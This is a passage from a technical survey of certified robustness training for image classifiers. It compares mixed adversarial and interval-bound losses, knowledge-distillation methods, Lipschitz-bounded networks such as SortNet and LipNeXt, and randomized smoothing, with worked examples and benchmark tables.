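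A different explanation may therefore matter more at large radii. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training forces the weights into a form that is easy to verify. Training on other bounds does this much less. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations leave many more ReLUs with input intervals that contain the kink at zero, which makes certification so difficult that the network needs this strong restriction to be certified, even if it could be robust without it. They say they do not know whether discontinuity and sensitivity are the only reasons tighter bounds often train worse.

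One of their experiments fits this view. They continued training the interval-trained network with smoothed CROWN bounds, which raised certified accuracy at 8/255 slightly, from 29.12% to 29.25%, and clean accuracy from 41.05% to 41.66%. The tighter bounds could improve a network that interval training had already made verifiable, but without that starting point, training with them ended four points lower.

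## Losses that mix attacks with bounds

The leading methods for ReLU networks combine interval training, which makes networks easy to verify, with adversarial training, which keeps them more accurate. Their training loss lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss.

On the small example network with t = 1, PGD finds a lowest margin of 0.4, and interval bounds give −0.2. With the two-class loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the adversarial loss is 0.513 and the verified loss is 0.798. Giving the verified loss a weight of α = 0.1 produces the mixture

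0.9 · 0.513 + 0.1 · 0.798 ≈ 0.54.

Lowering t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the verified loss by 0.154 but the mixture by only 0.015, because the adversarial loss doesn't depend on t. The mixture therefore pushes t down much more gently, so other training examples can more easily push it back up. As shown earlier, at t = 1 linear bounds prove robustness at both (1, 0) and (0, 2), but interval bounds can't. Training on a mixture can end with such weights, which is acceptable because a stronger verifier checks the network afterwards.

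*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* calls a loss "expressive" if increasing a single parameter α from 0 to 1 takes it continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss without ever decreasing it. A developer can then choose any compromise between adversarial and verified training by setting α. The term "expressive" dates from 2024.

### Intervals on a small box

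SABR, published in 2023, propagates intervals from only part of the perturbation set. Mao and colleagues describe the procedure in *CTBENCH*:

1. Run PGD to find a bad input in the perturbation set.
2. Place a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1, and shift the box if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set.
3. Propagate intervals from this box and compute the loss from the resulting bounds.

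On the small network, PGD ends at (0.7, 0). With λ = 0.1 the box has a radius of 0.03, so its centre moves to (0.73, 0). Each hidden neuron is then at least 0.67, the bound on the margin is 0.34, and the loss is again about 0.54. With λ = 1 the box fills the square and the loss equals the full verified loss, 0.798.

A smaller box gives narrower intervals in every layer, so training doesn't have to restrict the weights as much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU by a constant factor, which weakens the restriction further.

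### Intervals in the first layers, attacks in the later ones

The error of interval bounds grows rapidly with depth, so TAPS, also from 2023, uses them only in the first part of the network. The bounds give a box that contains every value the first part can output. PGD then searches this box for values that raise the loss of the second part.

The box usually includes values that no permitted input produces, which makes the loss too high. The attack may miss the worst values in the box, which lowers the loss and partly cancels this error. The small network is too shallow to benefit. If the split comes after its hidden layer, PGD finds the corner of the box where both neurons are 0.4, and the margin there is −0.2, the same as the interval bound.

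TAPS runs a separate attack for every class, because a certificate has to compare the correct class with each of the others. According to the formulas for training computation in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, TAPS would need about 11 times the computation of ordinary training for a ten-class network split into two equally demanding halves, even with a single attack step. SABR would need about three times the computation of ordinary training. A variant called STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set.

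### Weighted sums

MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses the weighted sum from the start of this section:

α·(verified loss) + (1 − α)·(adversarial loss).

The closely related CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. On the small network with α = 0.1, the mixed margin is 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · (−0.2) = 0.34, which gives a loss just below that of MTL-IBP. With cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss for the same α.

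When the loss includes interval bounds, a one-step attack is often enough, and it takes very little compute. Mądry and colleagues found that training against one-step attacks alone failed at large radii. Mao and colleagues suggest that interval bounds help because they leave fewer ReLUs that switch on or off near each input, which makes the loss smoother, so even a weak attack finds inputs close to the worst case. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, they sampled points around each image and counted the ReLUs that switched. An interval-trained network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

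The best weight α depends strongly on the radius. AD-CERT, a 2026 method described below, combines its two terms in the same way. It uses α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

A 1% weight on the verified loss can still have a large effect, because the verified loss may be far higher than the adversarial loss. On the one-input network with a hidden dip, PGD started at 0 gives an adversarial loss of 0.31, while the crude bound of −39 on the margin gives a verified loss of 39. With α = 0.01 the mixture is 0.70, more than half of which comes from the verified loss.

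If α is too small, the network becomes hard to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tests eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

*CTBENCH* supports using small weights at small radii. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with tightness, the measure of how well a network suits interval bounds. At small radii, the networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy. At large radii there was no clear relationship, and the best networks were much tighter. This agrees with the earlier results for linear relaxations.

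### A training loss below the worst case

Unlike a verified loss, a mixed loss below log 2 does not guarantee a positive margin on the whole perturbation set. With α = 0.005, the network with the hidden dip has a mixed loss of 0.51, although it is wrong at x = 0.2 and its worst-case loss is 1.31.

SABR can miss this failure. If PGD starts at 0 and λ is 0.1, the small box runs from −0.03 to 0.03. As in adversarial training, the loss is then 0.31 and the weights that create the dip receive no gradient. MTL-IBP gives them a gradient because its interval bound covers the whole perturbation set, though the small coefficient on that bound reduces the failure's influence on the loss.

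None of this affects the soundness of the final certificate, because the verifier doesn't use the training loss when it checks the finished network. A loss that was too low can still leave more images unproved or misclassified.

One practical drawback of training on an unsound estimate is that the loss no longer reliably indicates which stage of training produced the best network. Mao and colleagues therefore average the weights from several stages when they train with MTL-IBP, and AD-CERT does the same.

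The networks also need a stronger verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast incomplete verifiers certified 51.35% of the test images for the original MTL-IBP network, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, where training puts more weight on the interval bounds, branch and bound raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 also use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

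CC-DIST, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares a student network's features, the values that enter its last layer, with those of a teacher. The teacher processes the unmodified image. For the student, the method calculates each feature on an attacked image and the feature's interval bounds over the perturbation set. It then mixes the attacked value with each bound, using the same α as CC-IBP, to get a lower and an upper value. The distillation loss sums the squared distance from each teacher feature to the farther of the two values. CC-DIST adds this loss, with a fixed weight, to the CC-IBP loss.

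The paper reports averages over six training runs with and without the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs.

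CC-DIST also works on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12% at a radius of 1/255. The interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues reached 15.96% and 6.13% in 2018.

AD-CERT compares the class probabilities of the two networks instead of their features. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α·(verified loss),

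where x is the unmodified image and x′ is the result of an attack on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. The verified loss still uses the correct label and ordinary interval bounds.

Apart from a constant, the first term is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. The usual label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows and training never reaches its target. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the student's ideal margin on the attacked picture is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* suggests that this makes the loss smoother. However, using the teacher's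 probabilities means the first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not strictly meet the definition of an expressive loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.8% of the test images, compared with 34.8% for CC-IBP, which uses no teacher. AD-CERT certified 35.4% with an ordinarily trained teacher and 35.0% when the teacher was given the attacked image. These differences are small, but most of the gain over CC-IBP remained with the ordinarily trained teacher, which was not robust.

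The same paper compares AD-CERT and CC-DIST using one teacher, training procedure and verifier for both. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.1 points higher on TinyImageNet, while CC-DIST's clean accuracy was 1.8 and 2.4 points higher. But both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one untuned value on TinyImageNet. At 2/255, CC-DIST's certified accuracy was 59.80%, 4.6 points below the average in its own paper. Most of the gap in certified accuracy therefore probably comes from the settings, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning could reduce it.

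### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for seven-layer ReLU networks. The first five rows come from *CTBENCH*. The CC-DIST figures are averages over six runs, while the AD-CERT figures come from single networks. The last three rows show older methods that Kaulen and colleagues retuned. For these, the table uses the configuration with the highest certified accuracy among those they list.

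| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
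| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| Intervals, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, mixing attacks with bounds clearly helps. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on intervals by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in clean accuracy. At 8/255, it raises clean accuracy by nearly 6 points but hardly changes certified accuracy.

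Ordinary training of the same architecture gives a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. CC-DIST therefore still loses a lot of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it comes within about four points of ordinary training on TinyImageNet.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* claims the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in every setting it tests. On TinyImageNet, however, the retuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same clean accuracy. The two results come from different software and tuning procedures, so they do not show that MTL-IBP is the better method. AD-CERT might also improve with the same amount of tuning.

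### How much of the progress was tuning

New methods often look better than old ones partly because their developers tune them more carefully. To make the comparison fairer, Mao and colleagues implemented the methods in one program for *CTBENCH*, with the same architecture, training schedule and verifier, and tuned each method's settings systematically.

Mao and colleagues also corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. In some programs, the means and variances used for normalisation changed between the attack and the calculation of the ordinary loss, so a single training step effectively used two different networks. Many published settings also led to overfitting, which Mao and colleagues reduced by penalising large weights more strongly.

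Retuning improved almost every method, including the old ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified accuracy of interval training rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%, and MTL-IBP's lead over it shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, a published lead of 0.47 points shrank to 0.13. The lead on TinyImageNet stayed at about 8 points. So mixed losses do have an advantage at small radii, but at 8/255 they had little advantage in certified accuracy even before the retuning.

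*CTBENCH* still reports one configuration per method, usually the one with the highest certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because most methods can give up some certified accuracy for higher clean accuracy, or the reverse. If one network has 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another has 78% and 64%, neither is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration matches or beats on both measures.

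To find these fronts, they used an automatic search that predicts promising settings from the results of earlier trials. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, with the same broad range of general settings for all methods. They used the complete verifier only for the final results, running it for up to 1,000 seconds per image on the best configurations, or on a selection of them when several were nearly identical.

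The search found better settings even for methods that *CTBENCH* had already tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 points in certified accuracy. One reason was the gradual change from the ordinary loss to the verified loss, which helped both CROWN-IBP and interval training after all.

The fronts also show that, at small radii, SABR is generally better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. One retuned SABR network, trained without a teacher, has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, close to the averages for CC-DIST. Distillation improved CC-IBP in a direct comparison, but better tuning of an older method can evidently bring a similar gain.

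### Little progress at large radii

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues tested, including plain interval training, contribute to the combined front. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and the published figures support this. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% certified accuracy with interval training in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026, a gain of less than one percentage point in five years.

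Differences this small may also be due to chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their configurations with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences as insignificant. In the table, AD-CERT leads the MTL-IBP results from *CTBENCH* by 0.67 points at 2/255, 0.43 points at 8/255 and 0.46 points on TinyImageNet. Only the first exceeds that threshold. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but the MTL-IBP results varied by 0.90 points.

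The same pattern appears on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where retuned interval training certifies 94.00% of the test images and AD-CERT certifies 93.98%. This may be partly because the methods fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six methods in this setting and found that all six networks failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, they would have had almost no failures common to all six.

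SortNet, a network without ReLUs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the limit at this radius does not seem to come from the images alone. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Tuning on the test images

A test set is meant to measure how a network performs on images not used in its development. If developers try hundreds of settings and keep the one with the best test result, some of that result is luck. Kaulen and colleagues cite *CTBENCH* as an example of this practice.

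To measure its effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test images. At 2/255, the resulting fronts were worse for every method, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. Some of the drop could also come from training on fewer images.

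Their main results also come from tuning on the test images, so the 30.67% for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet is probably too high. The individual certificates are still valid, but a user will probably certify a smaller share of new images than the table shows.

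## Guarantees from network structure and from added noise

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet certifies more images than any of the ReLU networks in the previous section. Its guarantee comes from its structure, which limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, whatever its weights. Such networks are called Lipschitz-bounded. Training them is verified training in the full sense, because the loss can include a proven bound on the worst case.

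Randomized smoothing also avoids bounding every neuron. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. It fits the definition of verified training only loosely, because training prepares the network for the noise but the guarantee applies to the vote and holds with high probability, not certainty.

### A radius from the margin

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Its value depends on the distance used to measure change. The perturbation sets in the previous sections limit the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any coordinate. Most work on Lipschitz-bounded networks uses the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

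If a two-class margin m has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r lowers m by at most L·r, so the prediction cannot change if r < m/L. In the small example network with t = 1, the margin is 1 at (1, 0) and has Lipschitz constant 2 in ℓ∞ distance. The certified radius is therefore 0.5, more than the 0.3 that the square requires.

With more classes, L usually applies to the whole vector of scores. In ℓ∞ distance, the winning score can fall by L·r while another rises by L·r, so the radius is the margin divided by 2L. In ℓ2 distance, the vector of score changes has length at most L·r, so the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·L·r, and the radius is the margin divided by √2·L.

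Computing this radius takes one forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise. It needs no separate verifier.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

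### Why multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds

If one layer at most doubles a change in its input and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most six. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof of this rule. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives an upper bound on L for any number of layers, which is quick to compute but usually far too high.

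The small network shows why. In ℓ∞ distance, its first layer has a constant of 2 when t = 1, because x1 + x2 changes by 2 if both inputs change by 1. The last layer adds the two hidden neurons, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, twice the true value, so the certified radius shrinks to 0.25, which is too small to cover the square.

The two worst cases cannot occur together. When x1 and x2 both rise by 1, the first neuron changes by 2, but the second, which receives x1 − x2, doesn't change. The last layer doubles a change only if both neurons change by equal amounts. Interval bounds ignore the same dependence and here give the same bound on the margin, 1 − 4 · 0.3 = −0.2.

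Better estimates of L require much more computation. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds than the product, but in their formulation the computation grows with the cube of the number of activation functions.

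Even the exact constant can be too pessimistic for a particular image, because it is set by the point in the input space where the margin changes fastest. On the one-input network with the hidden dip, the margin changes by up to 200 per unit inside the dip. The certified radius at 0 is therefore 1/200 = 0.005, although the nearest failure is 0.195 away. This certificate is far too cautious, but it is sound, unlike a conclusion of robustness drawn from PGD's failure to find the dip.

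### Orthogonal layers

In ℓ2 distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Multiplying the constants of two layers gives the exact constant of the combination only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most. In ordinary networks these directions seldom match.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they stretch every direction by exactly 1. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. For any change v to the input,

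‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²,

so the layer rotates or reflects the change without altering its length. A stack of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, however deep it is. In the small network with t = 1, the first layer happens to be √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and the constant of the last layer is √2. Their product, 2, is the true ℓ2 constant.

The ReLU activation function never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can erase that distance because it turns all negative numbers into 0. Many Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore use functions that preserve distances better, such as the absolute value or a function that sorts its inputs in pairs.

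Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues describe several remedies. A penalty in the loss can pull the weights towards orthogonality, but in practice it only gets them close. A formula can turn any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one, but training must then evaluate the formula and its gradient at every step. Finally, the optimiser can update the weights so that they stay orthogonal, as it does in LipNeXt, described below.

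### Training for a large margin

A network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is useless. Training therefore has to produce large margins on the data while the structure keeps L fixed. For a wrong class j and the correct class k,

uⱼ = fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x) + √2·L·ε

is an upper bound on how far j can score above k within ℓ2 distance ε of x. Substituting it into the verified loss, log(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)), gives the same loss as in interval training, with a different source for the bound. Brau and colleagues describe it as ordinary cross-entropy with an offset subtracted from the correct score, and add a temperature that makes the loss smoother.

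Fixing L is essential because the network could otherwise raise its margins by multiplying all its scores by 100, which would also multiply L by 100 and leave the certified radius unchanged.

One later loss, EMMA, adjusts the offsets for each image according to the closest competing class. Another gives less weight to images whose margin is already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

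### SortNet

Orthogonal layers do not preserve ℓ∞ distance. For example, rotating the input change (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which raises the largest coordinate from 1 to √2. In a network with ordinary layers, requiring the absolute weights into each neuron to sum to at most 1 keeps the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this restriction severely limits even very simple classifiers.

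Comparing the largest of d inputs with 0.5 shows whether any of them is 1, if each is either 0 or 1. The answer stays correct when every input changes by less than 0.5. An ordinary neuron with weights 1/d instead computes the average, which rises only from 0 to 1/d when one input switches on. Even with the threshold halfway between those values, changing every input by slightly more than 1/(2d) can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some datasets of this kind, no network with ordinary layers and this restriction can tolerate changes larger than 1/(2d), however large the network is. With 784 inputs, as on MNIST, that limit is about 0.0006.

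The maximum is a special case of sorting, and SortNet builds sorting into every neuron:

1. Add a learned offset to each input and take the absolute value.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up with the weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1.

If no input changes by more than r, the value at each position in the sorted list changes by at most r. The weights sum to at most 1, so the neuron's output also changes by at most r. With ρ = 0, only the largest value affects the output, which is then the ℓ∞ distance between the neuron's input and a learned reference point.

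Sorting would make training slow, so training instead drops each value at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. For example, the third-largest value becomes the maximum if it is kept and the two above it are dropped. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ², which equals the value's weight in the sum. The random maximum therefore equals the sum on average, and Zhang and colleagues report that training takes about as much computation as training a standard network.

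*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that SortNet has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which are 1.15 and 4.55 points higher than AD-CERT's. But SortNet's certified accuracy is 8 points lower than AD-CERT's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (56.94%) and 10 points lower on TinyImageNet (18.18%). On MNIST, the two are within one point of each other at both radii.

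### LipNeXt

Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, and their accuracy on ImageNet was poor. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train orthogonal networks with one and two billion parameters by reducing the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal and by replacing convolutions.

An update to an orthogonal matrix W works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and remove the part that would break orthogonality. What remains gives a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A.
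2. Multiply W by the matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, where I is the identity matrix. The exponential of such an A is always orthogonal, and so is its product with W.
3. Because A is small, compute only the first few terms.
4. After each pass through the training set, replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle. For an angle of 0.03 radians, the series truncated after A²/2 stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many updates, so the last step is still necessary.

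Convolutions are difficult because they mix neighbouring pixels, which usually loses information. For example, averaging neighbours turns a row of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. Hu and colleagues claim that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel (the small grid of weights that slides over the image) has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

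Their claim is true for kernels up to half the width of the image, but false for some larger ones. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances. To see why the claim holds for the smaller kernels, suppose a one-dimensional kernel has several nonzero entries, the first a and the last b. If we shift a copy of the kernel so that its first entry lies on the original's last, the two overlap only there, and their inner product is ab. This is nonzero, but preserving distances would require it to be 0.

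LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of the channels in each block by one pixel, in four different directions, and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, and most channels then pass through an absolute value. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without shifts, and 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ℓ2 radii. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

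| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt has more than twice the clean accuracy of LiResNet and 8 points higher certified accuracy, but it is about 40 times as large. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when both train only on real images. The lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet also trains on images from a diffusion model. So at this smaller radius, extra data improved certified accuracy almost as much as having 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it might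 gain from them too.

None of these figures can be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results in the previous sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of √3072·ε, about 55ε, from its centre. An ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 therefore covers a box of radius only 0.65/255. Covering the box of radius 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about 12 times larger. The 8/255 box doesn't cover the ℓ2 ball either, because the ball permits a change of 36/255 to a single value. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 therefore doesn't mean it is more robust than SortNet.

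### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one. Given an image x, it makes many noisy copies, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often on these copies. Small adversarial changes to x have little effect because the noise is much larger than the changes.

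Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derive how large a change the vote can withstand. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of x, and suppose an attacker moves x by δ. For two classes, the argument is:

1. Assume nothing about the base classifier except p, and look for the one on which the attack does most damage.
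2. The attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Class A loses most if its region consists of points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. The ratio between the two depends only on a point's position along δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. Along δ, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For class A to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.
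4. Class A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses this boundary.

The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. With p = 0.9 the radius falls to 0.64, and with p = 0.5 it is zero. The formula also holds for more than two classes, since the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier. Earlier formulas for smoothing gave smaller radii.

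The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. This bound comes from the noise, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network gets its bound from its layers. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero where class A has exactly half the vote, so it acts as a margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives R.

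The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the base network without noise. The network with the hidden dip is wrong between 0.195 and 0.205. With noise of σ = 0.15 around the input 0, about 1.1% of the noisy copies land in that interval, so p is 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.34. This radius covers the whole perturbation set from −0.3 to 0.3, including x = 0.2, where the base network is wrong. The smoothed classifier is right at 0.2 because about 97% of the noisy copies of that input fall outside the dip.

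### Training with noise and estimating the vote

A network trained in the usual way usually does badly on very noisy images, so p is low and the certificates are small or absent. The basic remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ as in the vote to every training image and minimise the ordinary loss.

The base classifier can misclassify a noisy copy of an image only if its cross-entropy loss on that copy is at least log 2. If the mean loss over the noisy copies is ℓ, the classifier therefore misclassifies at most a fraction ℓ/log 2 of them. For example, a mean loss of 0.0069 guarantees that p is at least 0.99, which gives a radius of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Training with noise thus lowers a loss that supports a guarantee, without computing any bounds on the neurons. Hu and colleagues note that newer methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. These methods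 can reuse an existing classifier without verified training.

Computing p exactly is not possible for a neural network, so certification relies on samples:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and select the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify a large number of new copies and count how often A appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p that is correct with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%.
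4. If the limit is above 0.5, insert it into the formula for R. Otherwise return no certificate.

If 99,000 of 100,000 copies return A, the lower limit on p is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15 instead of 1.16. The sample size limits the radius even if all the copies agree. If all 100,000 do, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91. With 1,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed 1.23.

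Hu and colleagues say the computation takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and Zhang and colleagues mention 100,000. Most experiments therefore certify at most 1,000 test images. A prediction without a radius can use fewer passes, but it still needs many.

Hu and colleagues also argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. An attacker who can submit thousands of inputs might encounter a false certificate. But if all copies agree, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The number of passes through the network is therefore a more serious drawback than the remaining uncertainty.

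### Results on ImageNet and the limit for ℓ∞ changes

Smoothing places no restrictions on the base classifier, so it worked on full-size ImageNet photographs when no other certified method did. Cohen and colleagues reported these results in 2019, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
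| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 255-step scale. More noise permits larger radii but destroys more of the image, which explains the fall in clean accuracy. Methods that remove the noise before classifying the image have since improved on the figures in the table.

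Even so, the 2019 classifier is well ahead of LipNeXt at radius 1, where the larger LipNeXt network has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The comparison is reasonable because both use ℓ2 distance, though the test images may differ. Scaling up has brought Lipschitz-bounded networks closer to smoothing on ImageNet, but they have not caught up.

Smoothing is much weaker against small changes to every pixel. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering an ℓ∞ box of radius 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. In the table, certified accuracy is only 12% at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Choosing a different kind of noise does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

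### Choosing between the methods

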